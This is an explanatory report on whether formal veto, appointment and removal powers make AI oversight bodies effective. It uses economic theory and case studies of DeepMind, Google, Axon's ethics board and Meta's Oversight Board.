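# Does formal veto power make AI oversight bodies effective?

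## What powers an oversight body can have, and how to tell whether they work

Companies that build artificial intelligence often set up an oversight body to check their executives on safety or ethics. It may be a panel of outside academics, a committee of the board of directors, or a trust with its own trustees. These bodies differ most in what they can do when the executives disagree with them. Some can only advise, while others hold formal power, meaning a right under a charter, contract or law to block a product, choose directors or dismiss the chief executive.

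Two cases suggest that formal power alone doesn't determine whether an oversight body gets its way. In 2019 Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, agreed to keep face recognition off its cameras after an ethics board with no binding powers advised against it. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within days.

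Axon's board relied on informal leverage, which is the ability to change a decision without any right to do so, through argument, reputation, publicity or the threat of resignation. OpenAI's directors had a formal right to decide but could not make their decision last. Comparing such cases is easier if we know which powers an oversight body can have and who must act before each one takes effect.

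### From advice to dismissal

The table runs from the weakest intrusion on the executives to the strongest.

| Power | What the holder may do | Who must act for it to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend for or against a decision | The executives, or the directors above them, must choose to follow it |
| Right to be consulted | See a proposal and comment before the decision | The executives must bring the proposal in time, then choose to follow the comment |
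| Veto | Stop one particular release, product or contract | The body must object in time; the company must obey, or a court or higher board must make it |
| Appointment power | Fill seats on the board of directors | The body must choose people, who must then win votes on the board and use its powers |
| Removal power | Dismiss the chief executive or a director | Those with the right must vote for it; staff, investors and a successor must then live with the result |

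An oversight body that can only give advice leaves the decision with whoever already held it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, note that an ethics board usually cannot force the company's directors to do anything, so its influence depends on whether they already take risk seriously. A duty to reply makes advice slightly harder to ignore. Gartner's *How to Prevent AI Dangers With Ethical AI*, which uses Axon's board as its model, recommends that senior leaders respond publicly to a board's recommendations.

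A veto can take two forms. Under an ordinary veto, a project goes ahead unless the body objects, whereas under an approval right, nothing goes ahead until the body consents, so a committee that is short of time or information delays projects simply by not acting. Neither form physically forces anyone to comply. Schuett and colleagues note that when an outside board holds its veto by contract, the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach of contract, and the contract may itself let the company's directors override the board.

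Appointment power is slower and broader. Its holder chooses the people who will make product decisions, but can't be sure they will act as expected. Removal power covers everything the chief executive does, so it is a clumsy way to stop a single product launch, because a board that uses it puts the whole company at risk. The outcome then depends on the company's constituencies, the groups whose cooperation it needs, such as staff, investors, customers and regulators.

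The stronger powers are uncommon even in written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. Only Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a clear oversight body outside its board of directors. The grades measure only written commitments, so directors at a company with a low grade may still step in.

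### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic theory that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority has little real authority if they lack the information to understand the decision.

Their model has a principal, for instance a board of directors, and an agent, for instance the management. The principal holds the right to choose among several projects, and at the start neither side knows which ones are good. Each can spend effort finding out. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. A principal who finds out picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she learns nothing and the agent learns everything, the agent proposes his own favourite, which is worth on average *αB*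 to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected gain, less the cost *g(E)* of investigating, is therefore:

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

An uninformed principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposals because her alternatives are to do nothing or to guess, and some projects are bad enough that guessing is too risky. Her approval is sensible, but it leaves the agent with real authority. If management always knows its own projects and the board understands three proposals in ten, the board decides those three and management decides the other seven, whatever formal powers the charter gives the board.

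Haste and overload make this worse. Aghion and Tirole show that when the principal can start investigating only after a proposal arrives, a short deadline makes the investigation more cursory and approval more likely. They mention company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved and usually have to accept the annual report. A safety committee that first hears of a model the week it launches is in much the same position.

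One exception, given in a footnote, matters a good deal for safety. The rubber-stamp result holds only if the principal likes any serious project at least as well as no project. If one of the projects would do her real damage, an ignorant principal can refuse everything until the agent produces information that rules that project out. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify. A committee that could never have designed the tests on a new model can still withhold consent until it sees results it can check.

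Holding a veto can also change how much the holder knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with formal authority works harder to learn about projects than one who has given it away, because she can act on what she learns. But if the two sides want very different things, the agent withholds helpful information for fear that a well-informed principal will overrule him. Formal authority may encourage him to share more when their goals are similar. A veto may therefore make a committee more diligent but its sources less forthcoming, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger in a given company. Aghion and Tirole give business examples that fit their results but do not test them statistically.

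An oversight body that can only advise can stop more harmful proposals than one with a veto if it is better at recognising them. Suppose that executives make 100 proposals, of which 20 would do harm. A body with a veto recognises 30% of the harmful proposals and blocks 6. An advisory body recognises 80% and objects to 16, and if the executives heed half of those objections, 8 harmful proposals stop. The body with the veto would have to recognise 40% of the harmful proposals to stop as many. The advisory body would stop fewer than the body with the veto if the executives heeded fewer than 6 of its 16 objections.

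This arithmetic treats all harmful proposals as equally harmful, which overstates the adviser's effectiveness if, as seems likely, executives give way most readily when they have little to lose. Suppose 4 of the 20 harmful proposals would each do ten units of damage and the other 16 would do one unit each, for a total of 56. If the adviser's 8 successes are all among the small cases, it averts 8 units, while the veto holder, which catches 30% of both kinds, averts 16.8 on average. The example also leaves out the 80 harmless proposals. Either body will sometimes object to one, and executives can ignore an adviser's false alarm but lose a good product to a mistaken veto. The example also assumes that the proposals stay the same, but executives who know who will judge them may propose something else.

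### Counting vetoes, and a better test

An oversight body is effective if the company acts differently than it would without the body. This requires that the executives wanted something, the body opposed it, it did not happen, and the result lasted.

Each condition guards against giving a body too much credit. If the executives didn't want the product, the body may only have approved a decision they had already made. If the body didn't object, someone else stopped the product. Even if it did object, customers or a new law may have stopped the product, so the timing and the company's stated reasons need checking. The last condition is needed because executives can wait and undo a halt years later. Such a halt should count as a delay, which may be valuable.

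The first condition is usually the hardest to establish, because companies seldom publish plans they gave up. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a record, made before each consequential decision, of who challenged it and whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to block them.

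Counting vetoes can understate an oversight body's power, because executives who expect a veto may never propose the action. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He illustrated it with a British Foreign Office official who could recall only one occasion when public opinion had forced a policy change. Friedrich replied that officials considered the likely reaction of the public and Parliament almost every day, and adjusted their policies before any clash could occur. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn that anyone who measures authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates has to correct for self-censorship.

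The US president's veto is the best documented, and its record supports Friedrich. Presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Most vetoes blocked minor bills, such as a 1947 bill for the relief of one child's guardian, so the total number of vetoes is a poor measure of power over important legislation. Veto threats appear to win concessions often. On Cameron's account, an actual veto requires disagreement and some uncertainty, usually because Congress misjudges what the president will accept. If each side knew exactly what the other would accept, the number of vetoes could fall to zero while the president still influenced the bills.

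Cameron acknowledges a weakness in this evidence, which is that every president has had the veto, so there are no presidents without it for comparison. Governors' powers vary somewhat across American states. *Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions* reports consistent evidence that the presence and strength of a governor's veto affect how state legislatures make law. The comparison with companies is limited, because a president has a large staff and independent sources of information, while an ethics committee may know only what the company tells it.

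A record with no vetoes may therefore mean that executives trim their plans to suit the body, or that the body never objects to anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a case closer to the second, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA. It had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, voiced concerns for years and used many of its lesser powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. They add that a high number of vetoes is also hard to interpret, since frequent stops may reflect a vigilant supervisor or sloppy work earlier in the process. Evidence from before the decision, such as an early draft, a proposal that changed after an objection or a launch date that slipped, can help distinguish between these explanations.

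### Should an ethics board's decisions bind the company?

Schuett and colleagues, writing seven months before the OpenAI dismissal, expected boards with legally binding decisions to achieve more of their goals and to be a more credible commitment to safety. But they thought that many companies would refuse to create such a board because it would take power from them, and that the law might limit how much power a company can hand over. They reasoned from board design and examples, and did not measure whether binding boards do better.

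The more serious difficulty they discuss seems to be structural. A board that is a separate legal entity can bind the company by contract, but it relies on public information and whatever the company chooses to share, and the company can withhold facts, misstate them or bury them in long documents. A board of employees hears much more, but it finds it very hard, perhaps impossible, to make its decisions binding, and senior managers can disband it. In the terms of the worked example, a separate board can enforce its veto but tends to recognise a smaller share of harmful proposals.

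A board without binding powers can still put pressure on a company. It can publish its view and invite a public outcry, and its members can resign. Employees can threaten to leave, which hurts the company most where talent is scarce, and shareholders can press the directors. These pressures depend on other people caring about the issue at the time, and none of them obliges the company to do anything.

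Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that universities, funders and others should create binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research for military use. They say ethics review without a veto fails because responsibility is spread so thinly that everyone can disclaim it, because institutions that hold back lose money and position to those that do not, and because completing the paperwork becomes a substitute for changing the decision. The veto they propose would be limited by thresholds fixed in advance, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation.

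Sahoo and colleagues support the argument with a small mathematical model. With their default values and six actors in the chain, only about 13% of responsibility is enforceable without a veto, and voluntary restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of these two figures gives the share of harm that even the fullest ethics review averts, about 2%. Adding a veto sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto prescribes, so the model assumes that the veto works. It leaves out missed dangers, defied rulings and capture of the committee, although Sahoo and colleagues list capture by hostile actors among the real risks and call for studies of actual veto decisions.

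A 2022 commentary in Fortune borrowed an approach from banking that tries to give one body both the right to block AI projects and the knowledge to judge them. It proposed that a company's AI committee have a veto over AI projects and that the committee's head, ideally the chief risk officer, sign off on every one. This would place the veto with someone who knows the business and sits on the executive committee, but who is also part of the management that the veto is meant to check.

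Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting a supervisory team inside each leading AI laboratory. Its members would have the same access to information as employees, but their pay would come from a pooled fund run by an independent body. The team could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or releasing a model above a set level of capability, and whoever held that power would not report to the chief executive. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but as of October 2026, as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

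Their design answers the complaint that overseers know too little better than an outside board does, but companies must still sign a contract that limits them, the obstacle Schuett and colleagues identified in 2023. It also raises the question of who checks the supervisor. Schuett and colleagues had suggested a central organisation to oversee the ethics boards of several companies, but Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that the question can ever be settled for good.

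## 2014 to 2019: advisory boards at DeepMind, Google and Axon

### DeepMind's board and Google's council

When Google bought DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence laboratory, in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board to keep the use of DeepMind's technology fair. Before the sale, the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an article in The Economist's magazine *1843* that 9to5Google summarised. The agreement barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI means AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks.

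That is a large formal power, but it covered a technology nobody had built, so it gave the board nothing to decide in the meantime. Outsiders did not even know who sat on it. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, describes one of DeepMind's early attempts at outside oversight. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a safety board meeting at Musk's company SpaceX in 2015 and heard DeepMind's plans. According to Mallaby, they then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, by helping to start a rival, OpenAI. An overseer needs to know a company's plans, and this one example suggests why executives may hesitate to share them.

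DeepMind's founders kept negotiating for independence for years, until Google ended the talks in April 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which drew on Olson's report, the founders had proposed a nonprofit legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. DeepMind's spokesperson said that it had explored different structures over the years and had "operational autonomy".

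The founders' scarce skills and good relationship with Google were not enough to make it give up control of a company it had already bought. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he told colleagues that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". The executive who now runs the laboratory reports to Google's chief executive.

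Google also set up an outside panel in the spring of 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to consider matters such as military uses of AI and algorithms that treat groups of people differently. Google cancelled the panel just over a week after founding it, as Piper reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial, according to an extract from Piper's article published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

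The panel never gave any advice, so employees were objecting to its members rather than its recommendations. Although they had no formal say over the panel, they ended it within days. This is good evidence that employees can influence Google's executives, but it doesn't show much about whether an advisory body can.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon's ethics board faced a similar complaint about its membership and survived. On 26 April 2018, the day the board first met, a coalition of 42 civil rights, privacy and technology groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, sent its members a letter. The coalition argued that the process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities.

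The fullest account of the arrangement is the Axon AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board's *First Report* (2019). The board's members wrote it with staff whose expenses Axon helped to pay, so it gives the view of people who chose to take part. They say Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined. Some were reluctant to sign the non-disclosure agreement that Axon required.

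Axon picked the first eight members. They suggested the later members, whom the existing board ratified. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, law, policing and civil rights. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the board's agendas and helped write its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

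The members say their job was to "guide and advise the company", and "not to formally approve particular products". They had a right to be consulted under operating principles that Axon published as commitments to the board. Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the members before launching it. It would explain the logic of its algorithms, the data behind them, their inputs and how people might misuse them. It would also tell the board about its data security and its tools for monitoring how police used its technology. An employee who thought the company was breaking these commitments could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command or to a designated board member.

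Axon's board had good access to information, which outside boards usually struggle to get, as Schuett and colleagues warned. Its members sent written questions to Axon's engineers and wrote that they had received all the information they asked for. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended their meetings.

Axon spent so much of the early meetings presenting products that the board members had little time to talk among themselves. In one case, they learned that a product was being developed shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of haste turns review into a rubber stamp. Axon responded by sending briefings and short videos ahead of time and by fitting meetings to its development schedule. The board also formed a subcommittee on face recognition, which held regular phone calls between meetings.

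The non-disclosure agreement required the members to keep a product confidential while Axon was developing it, and to stay silent about it if Axon dropped it. They could discuss it freely once Axon made it public. A member who objected to a secret project could not warn the public until the launch, when a warning would do less good. The agreement also hides some of the board's possible successes, since nobody outside can count the products that Axon abandoned on its advice. The members wrote that their deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon developed and what those products were like, but they could give few examples. In practice Axon was more relaxed than the agreement required, and as far as the members knew, it had approved every request to share information with journalists.

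Axon's board members could point to employee training on implicit bias, which the company introduced at their suggestion. They had less to show on police use of Axon's products, a more expensive issue for the company. In the early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how police used its products or patrol misuse. The members kept pushing back, and by June 2019 they could report "very productive" conversations but no new policy.

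### The June 2019 report and Axon's reply

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. Its members distinguished three functions that people often confuse. Face detection finds a face in a picture, and re-identification follows the same face through a video. Axon was working on both for software that blurs faces before police release footage, and the board supported that work because it made footage easier to publish. The members were worried about the third function, face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. They noted that what Axon learned from the blurring software could later serve other purposes.

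The board worked through three uses that it expected to be among the less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each was harder than it looked. Asking for the driver's consent at first seemed a good safeguard, but the members then questioned how freely anyone consents to a police officer's request. A list of wanted people could grow to include everyone with an open warrant, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences. The board gave no final verdict on any of the three uses.

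Its main finding was that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". Vendors often advertised accuracy of about 99%, but the members called such figures meaningless without the test conditions. Body cameras move, the light changes and faces appear at odd angles. The members preferred to ask how often a system matches the wrong person (a false positive) and how often it misses the right one (a false negative). If a camera scans 1,000 passers-by, one of whom is wanted, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the officer gets about ten false alerts and at most one true one. Each false alert may prepare the officer for a confrontation with an innocent person.

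Errors of both kinds were also more common for people of colour, women and young people. The board said the technology should stay "on the shelf" until it performed far more accurately and equally well across such groups. Even then, the members would only reconsider whether using it on body cameras could be ethical. They also opposed any system that police could customise freely, and did not want any city or state to adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

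The board recommended that Axon commit not to develop face matching products, whether for its cameras or for Axon Evidence, the online service where police store their footage. It also asked for a public response, which Smith gave on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. He presented the decision as following the board's advice and said that the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

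Smith conceded less than the board had asked for. The board wanted Axon to stop developing face matching products for both its cameras and its evidence service, and had set conditions for reconsidering the matter. Smith promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", which left the timing to Axon. He added that the company's AI team would keep evaluating the technology and keep the board informed. This was consistent with the board's own advice to invest in fairer training data, but it meant that work towards a usable product could continue.

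Many commentators that day missed the difference. The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products* announced that Axon had agreed not to proceed with development. The EFF, a digital rights group that had signed the April 2018 letter, pointed out that Axon's statement still allowed it to add face recognition later. Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition* noted that, despite the promise, a police department could download its Axon recordings and run them through another company's face recognition software.

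### Why Axon agreed

On a simple reading, a board with no power told a company not to build something its executives wanted, and the company obeyed. Whether this reading is right depends first on how much the executives wanted to build it.

In April 2018, Smith said that Axon was not building face recognition but had it "under active consideration", according to a Washington Post article that the video software company BriefCam reposted as *Facial recognition may be coming to a police body camera near you*. He called it "naive and counterproductive" to say that police should not have such tools. Axon also had a commercial motive. Cameras were getting cheaper, and the company was turning to software subscriptions for revenue. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) observed that real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions.

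Axon's conduct supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Kairos, a face recognition company, refused to supply Axon with its software (Biometric Update, *Kairos refuses contract to provide Axon with facial recognition system*). Three patent filings by Axon on face recognition came to light in 2019. Axon replied that it was working on a tool for blurring faces (Biometric Update, *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras not in development*). Companies patent many things they never make, so the filings show that Axon wanted to keep the possibility open, but not that a launch was near.

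By 2019 Axon apparently had no face-matching product for the board to stop. The company told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Smith had said in August 2018, when the board had met only once, that the technology was not accurate enough to guide police decisions. In May 2019, a month before the report, he told Quartz that Axon had "paused" until it understood how to proceed.

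The pause came before the report but after the board had begun giving advice. By then Smith had attended meetings with the members for a year, and the subcommittee on face recognition was already at work. He may have paused because he could see what the members were going to say, which would be an example of Friedrich's anticipated reactions. Or he may have had his own reasons and let the board announce the pause. The published record fits both accounts.

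Axon faced several other pressures to do the same. The 42 groups had asked for much more than the board did, calling real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical to deploy" and saying that no safeguard could ever make it acceptable. They had described the racial disparities and the danger of fatal mistakes before the board began work. The board said that the technology was not ready yet, so Smith could meet part of the groups' demand without accepting a permanent ban. He had told NPR that it was counterproductive to say a technology "is unethical and should never be developed", and the board had not said that.

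Legislators were also moving to restrict face recognition. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it in May 2019, and in June, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were close to voting on similar bans. A California bill, AB 1215, threatened Axon more directly because it would prohibit face recognition and other biometric surveillance on police body cameras statewide. The bill had passed the lower house in May and awaited a Senate vote, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. A company deciding in June whether to invest in the product had to allow for losing its largest state market. The bill may therefore have influenced Axon, but this is an inference from the timing, since Axon did not say so in any of its published statements.

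The state of the technology may have mattered most. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found in 2018 that leading commercial systems correctly identified the gender of lighter-skinned men about 99% of the time, but of darker-skinned women only about 70% of the time. Matching a face to a name is harder than identifying gender, especially with a moving camera. Body cameras also lacked the battery life to scan faces throughout a shift. Friedman told The New York Times that it "could be years" before the accuracy was fixed, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. A camera that led officers to stop the wrong people would have exposed Axon to lawsuits and damaged the reputation its contracts depended on. Smith had acknowledged this risk in 2018, when he said that companies that get such things wrong "pay a big price".

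Waiting, by contrast, did Axon little harm. It gave up no existing revenue and did not have to withdraw anything from customers. There was some risk of falling behind, since Motorola was already selling face recognition to police. But Axon supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies, and departments that already had its cameras could later receive the feature much as they received any software update.

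Axon's response to the board's other requests supports this explanation. The civil rights coalition wanted Axon to refuse to sell to departments with poor safeguards. In 2018, the Cato Institute's *Seeking Good Body Camera Policy* predicted that Axon would not do this because it would lose sales. The prediction still held in June 2019, when the board could report only conversations about Axon's responsibility for how customers used its products. Axon gave way more slowly on the terms of its existing business than on a product it did not yet have. With so few decisions to compare, this evidence is only suggestive.

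The board still made some difference. In May, Smith had only mentioned a pause to a reporter, and he could have dropped the idea without explanation. He later made a public commitment in response to the report's published reasons. Axon also could not easily dismiss the board's finding as the view of activists who did not understand policing, because the board included people from law enforcement and had examined the problem with Axon's own engineers.

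Rejecting the board's advice would have embarrassed Axon in a way that rejecting the coalition's letter did not. Axon had chosen most of the board's members, paid them and cited them as proof that it took ethics seriously. If it had gone ahead anyway, they could have criticised it publicly or resigned, and the groups that had refused to join could have said they were right. The board had the most leverage in its first year or so, when its credibility was still in question and Axon had the most to gain from being seen to listen.

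On the day the report appeared, the ACLU of Northern California cited Axon's decision as a reason for California to pass AB 1215, and urged Microsoft and Amazon to act as well. The board and the legislators may have strengthened each other's positions, so it is harder to divide the credit between them.

The board probably turned a tentative pause into a public promise and made it harder to abandon. There is little sign that the board stopped a product that Axon would otherwise have sold in 2019. Smith's later account, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), leaves the board out. He recalls that police agencies "wanted" the technology and that concerns over bias, accuracy and oversight compelled Axon to stop. He was announcing new trials, so he had a reason to present the halt as the company's own choice. His 2019 promise set no test that the technology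 had to pass and gave the board no say in when the halt would end.

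## 2020 to 2026: Meta's Oversight Board, with binding rulings and non-binding advice

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets an outside Oversight Board order it to take down a particular post or put it back, a power that Axon's board never had. The Oversight Board, which chose its first cases in October 2020, can only advise Meta on the general rules for posts. Because the same members deal with the same company in both roles, we can compare binding and advisory power within one body.

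The board judges what people post and has no say over the release of AI models. It is relevant here because no other technology company has let outsiders overrule it for so long, and because its cases now often concern AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) because it contained hate speech against refugees. The board also examines the software that removes posts automatically, and in 2021 it found that this software was taking down posts meant to raise awareness of breast cancer. Meta responded with a new system, which over 28 days in 2023 sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

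### How a case reaches the board, and who pays

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including 8 referrals from Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. It issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

Those decisions came in three types, which the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes as equally binding. Thirty-two were standard decisions, with a full review and recommendations. Two were expedited decisions on urgent events. The other 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the board has picked the case.

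Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling unless doing so could break the law. If Meta finds identical posts in a similar context, it only has to consider whether it is feasible to treat them the same way. A ruling can therefore leave most of a problem in place. In 2026, for example, the board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim campaigner, but the video was part of a viral series of similar posts across social media.

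The board has recently gained some power over whole accounts as well as posts. It issued its first ruling on a permanently disabled account on 4 June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

The board advises Meta on policy by attaching recommendations to its rulings and by writing longer advisory opinions on questions that Meta submits. Meta has to reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it can reject it.

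Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't punish the board for a ruling by taking back money it has already committed, although it can decline to commit more. In 2024 it added $30 million to keep the board running through 2027, according to the annual report. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a blog post by the board, reports a larger commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

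### Rulings carried out and advice accepted

Meta has kept its promise to honour rulings on individual posts, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years. The board is judging its own effectiveness, but the claim is credible because a user could easily see if Meta had defied a ruling.

Compliance with advice is harder to measure. The board's staff check Meta's progress themselves and ask for proof. They had classified 315 recommendations by 18 August 2025, according to the annual report.

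| The board's assessment | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Carried out in part, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 | 8% |

Meta has demonstrably carried out about a third of the board's recommendations, at least in part. The board's five-year review claims that Meta has "implemented 75%" of them, but the total in the table comes near that figure only if we also count work still in progress and work for which Meta has published no proof.

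Meta's own count is even more generous. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Recommendations it has only agreed to consider therefore count towards the 80%.

Meta also calls some recommendations complete after declining part of what the board asked for. The board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks. It asked Meta for a list of the former users and how long each had waited. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta cited privacy in refusing to share the list, described improvements to the application process and marked the recommendation complete.

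These percentages don't reflect how important each recommendation is. Meta's public table of its responses, *Oversight Board recommendations*, lists a clarification about selling animals and a proposal for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content as one line each. Meta partly accepted the clarification in early 2026 and rejected the proposal in May.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 7 January 2021, the day after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook (renamed Meta later that year) suspended the president's accounts indefinitely. Two weeks later, its executives chose to refer this unusually important case to the Oversight Board for a binding ruling.

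The board upheld the suspension on 5 May. It found that two of Trump's posts during the attack had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence. But it refused to endorse an indefinite suspension, which Facebook's rules did not provide for. It gave Facebook six months to review the case and choose a penalty that its rules allowed. The board declined to choose the penalty itself, saying that Facebook was trying to avoid its responsibility.

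Facebook replied on 4 June. It set the length of the suspension itself, at two years from 7 January 2021, after which it would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded. It also published new penalties for public figures who break its rules during unrest. Meta also made the decision to end the suspension, announcing in January 2023 that it would let Trump return, with stiffer penalties for any new offences.

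The ruling led Facebook to replace an open-ended penalty with a fixed one and write down rules it had lacked. But the board agreed with the executives on the larger question of whether to suspend Trump, so we can't tell from this case whether Facebook would have obeyed an order to restore the account against its wishes.

The advice that came with the ruling took longer to have an effect. The board asked for a policy on how to act in a crisis, and Meta created one in August 2022. The board also asked Facebook to publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. Meta did not declare this recommendation partly complete until its report on the second half of 2025. As evidence, it cited figures for member countries in the reports it files under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Because Meta publishes this data under a law, the board may deserve little credit for it.

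### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech. The Star reported in *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) that users could now call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as household objects. Meta would stop scanning for less severe violations and focus its automated systems on offences such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, but Meta gave no data on error rates.

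The board had no right to be consulted, and it is unclear whether Meta spoke to its members informally. Meta did not request an advisory opinion first, although it had done so in 2022 when considering whether to relax its rules on COVID-19 misinformation.

The board's first statement welcomed a rethink of fact-checking, but Michael McConnell, one of its co-chairs, speaking only for himself, said the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 the board criticised the overhaul and made 17 related recommendations. It asked Meta to work out how the new hate speech rules might harm LGBT people and users outside the West, to reduce those harms and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules.

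Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether these steps were feasible. Its table of responses still showed the same status a year later. The board could rule on individual posts that the new rules allowed, but it could not bring back the old rules or the fact-checkers.

Meta did ask the board for advice before taking Community Notes abroad. In November 2025 the board agreed to write an advisory opinion on the narrow question of which factors Meta should weigh in the expansion. It advised that, where the notes themselves could put people at risk, Meta should wait until it could show that it had dealt with the danger. In June 2026 Meta accepted part of the advice.

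By September Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board warned that the notes were not a sufficient replacement for professional fact-checking and urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta was suggesting that it could end its work with fact-checkers (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). The board had helped shape how Meta introduced the notes, but Meta still controlled whether they would replace fact-checking.

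### The board's position in 2026

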